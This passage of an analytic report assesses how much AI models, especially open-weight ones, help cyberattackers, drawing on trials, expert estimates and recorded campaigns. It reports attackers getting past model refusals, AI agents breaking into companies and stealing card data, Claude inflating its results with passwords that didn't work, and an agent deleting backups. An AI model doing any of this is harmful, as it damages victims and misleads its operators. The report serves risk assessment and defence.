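Neither result comes from an independent tester. They also don't show how a typical company's security staff would perform, because these defences were automated or designed specifically against AI. But both suggest that an AI attacker's success depends heavily on whether anything responds to it. Alias Robotics' upper figure of 55% also shows that an automatic defender doesn't always stop the attack.

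Booz Allen's main index doesn't penalize a model for being noticed, so a noisy model and a stealthy one that reach the same stage get the same score. The firm describes its network as defended and recorded the attacks with intrusion sensors, but it used those records to check how far each model had got.

### Live networks

A simulation can also leave out the old machines, forgotten accounts and half-finished projects that accumulate on a real network. The ARTEMIS study, which Lin, Jones and colleagues published in December 2025, compared how well ten security professionals and several AI agents found flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built to coordinate many agents at once, came second overall. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct.

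ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, while other AI agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the harness was important here too. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The AI agents were good at searching systematically and following several leads at once, but they raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs that needed a mouse and a screen.

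This trial is stronger evidence than a range about whether AI can find real weaknesses in a large organisation. It is weaker evidence about breaking into a major company, because a university network is unusually open and the university had agreed to the test, so its staff weren't trying to drive the intruders out. The agents also used closed models, such as GPT-5. By late 2026, open-weight models had overtaken those on many tests, so a similar trial with open-weight models might well produce a similar result, but nobody appears to have published one.

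UK AISI has also tested models on its own live systems. Several models found and exploited serious flaws that its staff had not known about. The most capable ones combined several flaws to move between systems and reach data they had no permission to see. Models that could read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also the most noise. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than the models had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. An outside attacker would have to sort through the reports without that engineer's help.

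### Fixes that attackers see first

In Epoch AI's trial of October 2026, GLM-5.3 built exploits for all six Firefox releases the researchers tried, at about $1,000 each, using published fixes that had not yet reached users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between publishing a fix and delivering it the "patch gap".

The researchers tried to simulate an unsophisticated attacker with limited money. For each release, they gave the model only information public on the release date. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model worked without further help after its first instruction. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The whole trial ran offline, so no real user was at risk.

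GLM-5.3 couldn't have remembered the fixes in the six Firefox releases from training, because Zhipu released the model in August and the fixes came out between 17 September and 26 October. It may still have known Firefox's older code well. A common objection to such tests is that models may rely on what they remember. In a separate test of finding flaws, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined.

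The $1,000 figure covers only the successful attack on each release. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six releases. A real attacker would need some of that preparation but could reuse it for the next release. The $1,000 figure is therefore a better estimate of the cost of continuing such attacks than of starting them.

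The trial had other limits:

- Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. They thought better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.
- The attacks on the most recent Firefox releases also relied on a separate flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.
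- The exploits could read files and saved logins on a visitor's computer. To use them against a company, an attacker would still have to get an employee to visit a malicious page, then turn whatever the exploit collected into wider access without being caught.

Within those limits, the trial is good evidence that GLM-5.3 helps less skilled attackers. Exploiting the patch gap previously took a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted frontier model. With GLM-5.3, it took a computing budget that many criminal groups could afford. None of the hosting providers the researchers used, including Zhipu, refused the work or intervened.

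Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it. If a developer publishes a fix just after one weekly release and an attacker needs 48 hours to build an exploit from it, users are exposed for up to five days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, that rises to six and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and move them from test versions to users faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, expect the same problem in phone operating systems and router software.

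A company can't close that gap itself, but it can reduce what an attacker gains from one employee's browser by limiting which systems a stolen login can open and watching for suspicious logins. Installing updates promptly still matters because each day of delay after the release gives an attacker more time.

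## Trials with people and expert estimates

GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits without help, but a model's score when working alone doesn't measure how much it helps a person. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks by itself. A specialist who solves 70% gains nothing if the model only solves tasks the specialist can already solve. A beginner who solves 5% might reach 60% by handing the work to the model, or stay at 5% because they can't set it up.

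Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how AI affects people's performance relative to the status quo, typically through a randomised controlled trial. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't.

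The measured uplift has a margin of error that depends on the size of the groups:

$$\text{uplift} = (p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the success rates with and without the model, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of people in those two groups. With 40 people in each and success rates near 50%, the margin is 22 percentage points either way, so a trial of that size can easily miss a difference that would matter.

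### RAND's trial

UK AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Researchers gave a series of hacking challenges to 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Only half could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them closed.

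The challenges covered operating on a network, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. They formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty, and participants had eight hours to work on them. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimated gains in completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant in either group.

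Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates because, even with random assignment, the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both, without helping equally at every later step. If this holds outside the trial, a major company should expect more people to try to break in and more of them to persist, but not necessarily more to get past its security team.

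Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. Refusals therefore seriously slowed about a fifth of the AI users. An equally capable open-weight model with its refusals trained out would not have slowed them this way, so it might have helped somewhat more.

Trial participants had eight hours and little reason to do more than a day's work. A real attacker expecting a ransom can return to the problem for weeks, ask other criminals for advice and buy whatever they lack. The trial could therefore understate what AI adds over a longer period, though its participants also had no defenders to deal with.

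### The same challenges, eight months later

The models RAND tested were soon outdated. In April 2026, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

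This study had no participants or control group, so it was not another uplift trial. Still, anyone who could install Claude Code could now apparently complete the harder attacks, which almost nobody in the first study had done. The novices of 2025 had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out themselves, while an agent does that work for the user. This removes much of the difference between how a model scores on its own and what a beginner can achieve with it.

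The time and cost figures may make the models look slightly better than they are, because in one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target system. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a danger in itself, because an AI agent might exploit a company that had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

The researchers conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. This is reasonable for neglected systems like those in the test. But the challenges had no active defenders, which the researchers argue future tests need. They also point out that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

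Nobody has reported running these challenges with an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 later matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so it could plausibly solve many of the challenges, though it was further behind on long attacks.

### Trials with open-weight models

At least one human trial has tested an open-weight model. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped people complete attacks on a network faster or more often. Llama did not significantly raise completion rates compared with using search engines, which is a stricter comparison than having no help at all. But the model is now more than two years old, so this result is no evidence about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

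The same paper did compare open-weight models with a closed one, on a different task. Llama 3 405B could automate moderately persuasive phishing conversations about as well as OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2 72B. The test measured how well the models performed by themselves, not how much they improved a human attacker's results.

No published trial appears to have given one group an open-weight model and another a closed one. Such a trial would come closest to showing whether open-weight models add anything to what attackers already have, but it would need far more people than RAND's. Suppose 10% of people complete an attack with the closed model and 15% with an unrestricted open-weight one. Researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A third group without AI would bring the total to about 2,000. New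 models might also replace both tested models before the results came out.

### Beginners or experts?

Some people expect AI to help beginners most, because a model gives them knowledge that experts already have. Others expect it to help experts most, because experts know what to ask for, notice mistakes and can finish the parts the model gets wrong.

RAND's figures of 18 and 5 points only weakly support the first view. If its participants were split evenly into four groups of about 39, the 13-point difference between novices and technical people could have a margin of error as large as 31 points. The technical participants were also not experts, so the trial provides little evidence about professional attackers.

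Hacking contests provide more data but less control. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams of AI agents supervised by people with 958 human teams in a three-day contest in November 2025. At least one challenge fell to 87 of the AI teams and 441 of the human ones. The advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the rankings, while the advantage in speed grew:

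| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams | AI teams' speed relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The solve-rate figures average the ratios for individual challenges, so a hard challenge that few human teams solved can raise them a lot. Across all attempts, the AI teams solved 27% and the human teams 16%, so the AI teams' rate was only 1.7 times as high. Part of the decline towards the top also occurs because teams that already solve 60% of the challenges can't do more than 1.67 times as well. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

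Hack The Box, which sells security training, doesn't report assigning teams at random, so the AI teams may have been better to begin with. It also defined the top teams by their contest results rather than their skill before using AI. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that less experienced teams were 12.5% slower with AI on average, whereas RAND's novices who finished were faster with it. These results don't settle whether AI saves beginners time.

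Skill in using AI may matter as well as skill in hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that people who rated themselves highly on both generally scored best. Of those with little hacking experience but strong AI skills, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% completed several challenges. Of those with neither skill, 85% completed one challenge or none. All the skill ratings were self-reported, and the 64% and 91% figures could come from a group of just 11 people. Still, the pattern may explain why "novice" has become ambiguous. A programmer who uses AI agents every day but has never hacked anything is a different attacker from someone with no experience of either.

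*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year and compared the novice's results with those of 29 people who had entered a contest the year before. The novice used an open-source harness for hacking agents. With only one subject over such a long period, the study can't separate the AI's help from what the novice learned.

These results suggest that AI increases success rates most for beginners on easy tasks, while it mainly makes skilled people faster. The added speed may be the greater danger for a major company, because an expert who could eventually have broken in without AI now leaves the security team less time to notice.

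### Asking experts to put numbers on it

Trials cover few attackers and AI models, so risk modelers fill the gaps with expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this as a temporary solution until uplift studies can supply more of the numbers, and notes that American nuclear regulators also use expert estimates. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* observes that few published risk models explain how AI's hacking abilities might lead to harm.

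Researchers led by SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, approached 43 security experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers considered a ransomware group of about ten people, with roughly $1 million, attacking firms of 75 to 250 employees. They estimated that, without AI, ten such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed technically, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million. Total losses would be about $100 million a year.

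The experts then imagined AI models that could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. For each level of ability and each part of the calculation, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop, then made all their estimates again.

Their arguments differed by stage:

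- On getting in, they mostly agreed that an AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help. The harder tasks involve exploiting flaws of the kind that let an intruder in, so an AI that could solve them might make entry almost certain.
- On spreading through the network, their estimates varied widely. Some thought that automating hours of human reasoning would help a great deal. Others doubted that AI would outperform people, and warned that trial and error could trigger alarms.
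- On locking the victim's files, some put the chance near 100% for the most capable AI, because only good backups or strong detection could stop it and most small firms have neither. A major company is much more likely to have both.
- On extracting a ransom, they disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

They also disagreed about whether AI would create more attackers. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

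The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five simulated experts. On the chances of success at each stage, these came within 6% of the human experts on average. The table shows some of the simulated estimates for the same scenario:

| Stage | Most likely chance with the best AI of late 2025 | 90% range | Most likely chance if AI solved all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 66% | 18–93% | 77% |
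| Running malicious code | 61% | 10–92% | 60% |
| Gaining wider privileges | 76% | 18–95% | 82% |
| Spreading | 70% | 45–86% | 71% |
| Locking files | 82% | 69–93% | 84% |

The estimates' ranges are far wider than the differences between the two levels of AI. With every stage included, the most likely chance of a successful attack rises from 1.6% (range 0.4% to 15%) to 4.4% (range 1.3% to 18%), but the two ranges overlap almost completely.

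Human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Modest disagreements multiply, so two experts who differ by a factor of 1.5 on each of four inputs differ fivefold on the annual loss. Several experts seemed unaware of how far their estimates were from the others'. Experts should arguably give a wider range when their estimate is unusual, but the correlation between how unusual an estimate was and how wide its range was varied from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. The simulated experts were often more cautious about quantities, and in some cases the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as theirs.

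For a larger company, with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue and better defences, the researchers relied only on simulated experts. The simulated experts predicted little increase in the number of attackers and a modest increase in successful attacks, while both rose clearly for small firms. The expected annual loss for large companies fell with the AI of late 2025. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrower ranges they gave, which excluded the most expensive outcomes. The apparent fall is therefore poor evidence that large companies are safe. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

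All these estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, whether by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They therefore can't show what open weights add, and they also leave out how defenders would respond. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that very profitable attacks could multiply rapidly, while companies would improve their defences after heavy losses. Either effect could outweigh the differences between stages in the table.

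Trial results might narrow the disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a similar exercise in biology, based on a randomised trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. Those estimates may still be wrong, and seeing the other forecasts may have caused some of the agreement. SaferAI's nine experts gave their estimates before RAND published either of its studies.

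## Recorded attacks that used open or foreign models

Expert estimates rely on guesses about how attackers would use a model, but some attackers have left detailed records of what they did, usually because they failed to secure their own servers. One of the most complete records comes from a man in Zhuhai, in southern China, who attacked some systems by hand and had an AI agent attack others.

### The operator in Zhuhai

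In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, described an attacker who calls himself a security researcher and maintains an automated feed of newly published software flaws. For his unattended attacks, he gave a DeepSeek model an open-source harness and let it choose its own targets. He used this foreign model through DeepSeek's own hosted service rather than running it locally, so DeepSeek could in principle see every request.

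Unit 42 recovered the log of one unattended session from May 2026. The agent started with a known flaw in a little-used product and found 84 installations of the product, one of them running a vulnerable version. The flaw couldn't be exploited there because the owner hadn't switched on the option it required. The agent abandoned the product as not worth more effort, compared how widely ten other families of software were used, and moved to a much more popular one.

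The agent found 25,209 installations of the new product in China, sampled about 100 and checked roughly 40. Most didn't respond, but three were running vulnerable versions. Exploiting the flaw required an online form that anyone could fill in, but every form the agent found required a login. The log ends after the agent tried more than 50 other systems without success.

The same man did much better by hand. Using ordinary scanning scripts and attacking different products, he took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He also spent several days targeting a government body in Malaysia. Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets, but that figure combines the manual and unattended attempts. He had also deleted a list of further targets, so these numbers don't give a success rate for either method.

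The products he chose may have been easier to break into, so the contrast doesn't prove that he was the better hacker. But the agent did show poor judgement. According to the log, it picked the second flaw largely because the published exploit was popular, and understood the exploit's requirements only after it had started looking for victims. An experienced attacker would normally read the requirements first, and a better model might too.

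The systems had no elaborate protection. Some ran outdated software, and a login page or an unused option stopped the attacks. Unit 42 concludes that the attacks narrowly failed and would have worked on systems with weaker settings. That is probably right, but an agent that a login page could stop posed little threat to a company with well-kept systems and a monitoring team.

Unit 42 also credits the agent with "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". This seems generous, since the man already had conventional scanners, which can check the versions of 40 systems quickly. The agent's newer ability was to abandon a failing plan and make another while he was away. It also kept its sample small, apparently to save on computing, so the figure of 25,209 installations overstates the scale of what it attempted.

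News coverage can blur the difference between autonomous and manual attacks. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) reports that the man used DeepSeek to target more than 460 systems and breach at least three organisations. According to Unit 42, he broke into those three by hand. Anyone counting incidents from news stories could therefore wrongly record a successful autonomous attack.

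### More attacks after adopting AI

In August 2026, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-linked hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using DeepSeek and other open models, according to CybersecAsia. The groups favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap, adaptable and good enough. They valued Western models, but getting past the safeguards took effort. Kimi K3 was more capable but too expensive to use widely.

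If TeamT5 is right about these preferences, benchmarks of the strongest open-weight models are a poor guide to what state-linked groups use every day. A group that wants to automate thousands of routine requests may care more about the price per request than about having the last few months of improvements.

The individual cases are modest. One group had DeepSeek write exploit code. Another used a model that TeamT5 believes was DeepSeek in an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system. A third used DeepSeek to collect about 1,000 internet addresses and map companies' domains. A fourth used Claude Code at a Taiwanese technology firm, but only after it had broken in.

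TeamT5 compared the same groups before and after they adopted AI, so the doubling it found may have other causes. The groups might have hired more people or received new orders, or TeamT5 might have become better at detecting them. A group that was already planning a bigger campaign would also have had a reason to adopt AI, so the plan could have caused both the adoption and the increase.

A comparison with similar groups that didn't adopt AI would help show how much of the increase was due to AI. If, hypothetically, those groups' attacks rose by 80% over the same period, AI would explain only the difference between 1.8 times as many attacks and twice as many, a gain of about 11%. TeamT5's researchers also couldn't always identify the model, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. The reported doubling is in attacks, so it doesn't show whether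 breaches also doubled.

Other attackers combine open-weight and closed models. *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes an espionage campaign from June 2026 whose logs the security firm Hunt.io found on an exposed server. DeepSeek V4-Pro worked out the attacks and wrote scripts, while Claude Code ran commands and kept the work going. The evidence that a Chinese group was responsible is indirect and consists of the language of the logs, the location of the servers and the choice of targets.

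The victims included eight Taiwanese companies in manufacturing and supply chains, a Thai government system holding employees' identity records, and an Afghan database of citizens' complaints. The hackers got in through flaws in public websites. In the United States they only surveyed NASA's web addresses and left some phishing pages unfinished. This account contains no sign that they got past an active security team at a major company. How the work was split between the two models also doesn't show how much DeepSeek added, because Claude might have been able to do DeepSeek's share too.

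### Hundreds of devices and two unusual programs

A less skilled attacker can also reach many victims by choosing easy ones. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, had gained access to more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. A firewall controls the traffic into and out of a network. These devices had weak passwords, required no second proof of identity, and had control pages that anyone on the internet could reach.

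In some organisations, the attacker then stole staff passwords and looked for backups, as ransomware gangs do before locking files. But the attacker tended to leave better-protected systems for easier ones. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability and attributed the campaign's reach to AI, which helped the attacker work more efficiently and at a larger scale.

Amazon mentioned only commercial AI services. Black & White Path's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude* describes what appears to be the same campaign and names both models. An exposed server held more than 1,400 files, including stolen firewall settings. The attacker had given both models information about the victims' networks to analyze. If the campaigns are the same, DeepSeek, an open-weight model, helped a weak attacker reach more victims, but the attacker also used Claude, a closed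 model, and a good password would have prevented most of the attacks.

Two programs from 2025 used open-weight models to write some of their instructions after reaching a computer, whereas malware normally arrives with its instructions already written. Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that one of them, LAMEHUG, worked this way. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies.

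A Russian group apparently used malware called LAMEHUG to attack Ukraine. LAMEHUG connected to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a Chinese model, through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. It used the model to generate commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. Malware has done both for decades without AI, so the model probably helped very little, though commands that vary might be harder for security software to recognise. It remained unclear whether the model's commands had worked on any victim's machine.

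The security firm ESET found PromptLock in August 2025 and announced it as the first ransomware powered by AI. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b without relying on an outside company to host the model. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built PromptLock as an experiment, and it had no victims.

### Espionage with a closed model

Attackers had already shown they didn't need open weights. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. AI Shield Daily's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Weaponized AI Coding Tools in Autonomous Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that the group breached up to four of the targets.

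This case is more relevant to attacks on major companies than most of the others because the group chose its targets, which included large technology firms, rather than attacking whatever was easy to breach. It succeeded in up to four of about 30 attempts, or at most about 13%. Anthropic hasn't named the victims or described their defences, so the four might have been the least protected of the 30. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them.

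Anthropic found the campaign by noticing suspicious activity on the hosted service the group used. If the group had run a model locally, no provider would have been able to see that activity. At the time, the group would have had to use a weaker model, but by July 2026 GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model newer than any the group could have had. A similar group could therefore probably repeat much of the campaign with open weights now. It is less certain that the group would breach more companies, because running the model locally would make it harder to detect but not more capable.

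Criminals have also used closed models in successful attacks. The security firm OpenAnalysis recovered records of an attacker who compromised at least 14 companies, mostly with Claude and with some help from OpenAI's Codex, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. Any estimate of how much open weights help attackers has to account for what they can already do with closed models.

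### Online shops

The strongest evidence that an open-weight model can break into companies comes from thefts at online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs a campaign from the attacker's server. Sela works for Gambit Security, an Israeli firm that sells protection against such attacks. The attacker wrote instructions in Chinese and wanted payment card details.

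Three agents shared the work. One used GLM-5.2, and later DeepSeek V4-Pro, to search for flaws. A second used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to carry out break-ins from start to finish. The third used Claude Opus 4.6 to direct the campaign, and also attacked some companies itself. The attacker had turned to Opus 4.6 after newer models refused the requests.

Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the attacker started 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". If each project had a different target, that is about one in four. Getting in usually took less than a day. The attacker stole at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and placed code that copies card details at checkout on five companies' sites. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gambit found such code on more than 100 other websites.

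Over 260 sessions with the directing agent, the attacker still typed 1,951 instructions, most of them short and only a few for each target. The instructions show that the attacker knew what kind of access to ask for and what to do next, so the campaign isn't evidence of what a complete beginner could do.

The $25 in the headline is the average cost of a completed scan. Sela estimates that the models cost $12,000 to $18,000 over the seven weeks covered by the records. If the attacker compromised only those 27 companies in that time, the models cost about $440 to $670 per company, which is still cheap for a stolen database. Gambit believes there were at least tens of other victims, which would make the cost per company lower.

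Sela lists "some level of access" to the assets of a Fortune 500 hospitality company and a major American airline. That phrase could cover anything from a forgotten web server to an important database. The 600,000 card records came from two companies, but the public account doesn't link the hospitality company or the airline to those records.

Gambit checked some of the agents' claims against stolen data and altered websites, and accepted others because those checks had gone well. This was reasonable for an interim report, and Sela warns that a few errors are possible. The agents also did damage that the thief had no obvious reason to want. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* that in one case an automatic clean-up deleted 180 database tables, including backups.

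A month later the security firm NorForge described a similar campaign, but this time the victims included well-known companies. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. The hacker had described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

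About one in 12 attempts succeeded. NorForge estimated that the models cost about $5,000, or $4 per attempt and $50 per breach, but Antipov notes that NorForge had no bills to confirm this. NorForge also inferred from the names of the agents' processes that they used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Code.

Reuters identified three of the victims as Deere, which makes farm machinery, Cummins, which makes engines, and SharkNinja, which makes household appliances. Their replies suggest that the hacker didn't get far:

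- Deere had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed".
- SharkNinja said that the hacker had reached a separate site with product support information.
- Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it.

These are the companies' own accounts, given soon after the attacks, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken overall. But the accounts fit a common pattern at large companies, which can protect their main systems well and still have dozens of old or outsourced websites that get less attention.

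One attack in NorForge's records followed this pattern closely. The agents found no weakness in a large company's main public application, so they searched old records for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel, spent hours testing it, and reported that they could run commands on its server. The technique impressed NorForge's researcher, who has nearly three decades of experience. It required skill as well as persistence, which comes easily to an agent.

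Similar thefts have continued. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes an attacker who scanned 26 payment and affiliate companies between 17 and 25 November. The security firm SOCRadar found 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors on the attacker's exposed server. About 400,000 of the cards were still valid, and 184,965 came with their security codes. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that AI agents carried out the thefts themselves. The victims' names aren't public. Payment processors should be harder targets than small shops, but this case can't be counted as a success for open weights because it isn't known which models the attacker used.

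### "Black October"

The theft from the retailers became public just before a month of alarming news that many security experts called "Black October". *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) includes under that name attacks by criminals with AI tools, newly found flaws, human errors, and AI developers' own agents taking unauthorised actions on the internet, so only some of the events are evidence about attackers.

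The two most serious flaws had existed for about a decade in the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers used AI to find them. The American cyber security agency said it hadn't seen anyone exploit them, then listed them as under attack five days later. That leaves defenders very little time, but it doesn't show whether the attackers used AI models, or which ones. People have long written exploits within days of a flaw becoming public.

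Security firms did see more work. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 of them:

| Firm | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold jump in emergency requests from regular clients |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its monthly average for 2026 |
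| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% |
| Sophos, Huntress | No change on a year earlier |

The firms measured different things against different baselines, so their figures can't be averaged. Some of the increase in requests may be double counting, because Sygnia ran out of staff on 29 October and turned away victims, who presumably called other firms. Frightened companies may also ask for help sooner than before.

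The most useful detail came from Rapid7, whose count of severe breaches stayed level while less serious intrusions rose. One would expect this if AI mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes and competent companies stop most of the additional attempts early. But this is only one firm's experience, and ransomware attackers told one of Sygnia's clients, an American company, that they were "too busy currently" to deal with its payment.

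These figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and neither do reports of some individual attacks. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an AI agent that attacked the programming platform OpenCode for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, but the published details don't include which model the agent used.

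Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the warnings about open-weight models were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had roughly the abilities that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, and he saw little public evidence of harm more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published at the end of October, Lambert (2026) largely kept that view but admitted he was nervous about it. He expects a costly period of repairs and doubts there will be a collapse.

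Evidence could prove his argument wrong, which is a merit, but a month without reported attacks is a weak test because attacks can stay hidden for longer than that. The campaign against the retailers, whose attacker used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek models, began in July and became public only on 22 September. None of the attacks described here has a confirmed link to GLM-5.3. The recorded attacks mostly involved the previous generation of open-weight models, so they can't yet show whether the newer ones make matters much worse.

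### Has an open-weight model caused a breach at a major company?

No public case establishes this. The table compares the cases in which the models are at least partly known.

| Case | Access route | Victims and their defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's operator (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek's hosted service | Outdated systems, some protected by a login | No breach by the agent |
| Hunt.io's campaign (DeepSeek, Claude) | Hosted for Claude, unclear for DeepSeek | Taiwanese firms and government bodies with flawed websites | Stolen records |
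| Amazon's case (apparently DeepSeek, Claude) | Commercial AI services | Over 600 devices with weak passwords | Access, in some cases to wider networks |
| LAMEHUG (Qwen) | Hosted by Hugging Face | Ukrainian government bodies, defences unknown | Unclear |
| PromptLock (gpt-oss) | Local | None, as it was an experiment | None |
| Anthropic's case (Claude) | Anthropic's hosted service | About 30 chosen organisations, some large | Up to four breaches |
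| Sela's retailers (DeepSeek, GLM, Claude) | OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models | Mostly online shops, plus some large firms, defences unknown | At least 27 compromised, 600,000 cards stolen |
| NorForge's websites (apparently DeepSeek, Claude) | Unclear for DeepSeek | Over 100 companies' websites, some on the edge of large firms | Access, with the extent of theft unknown |

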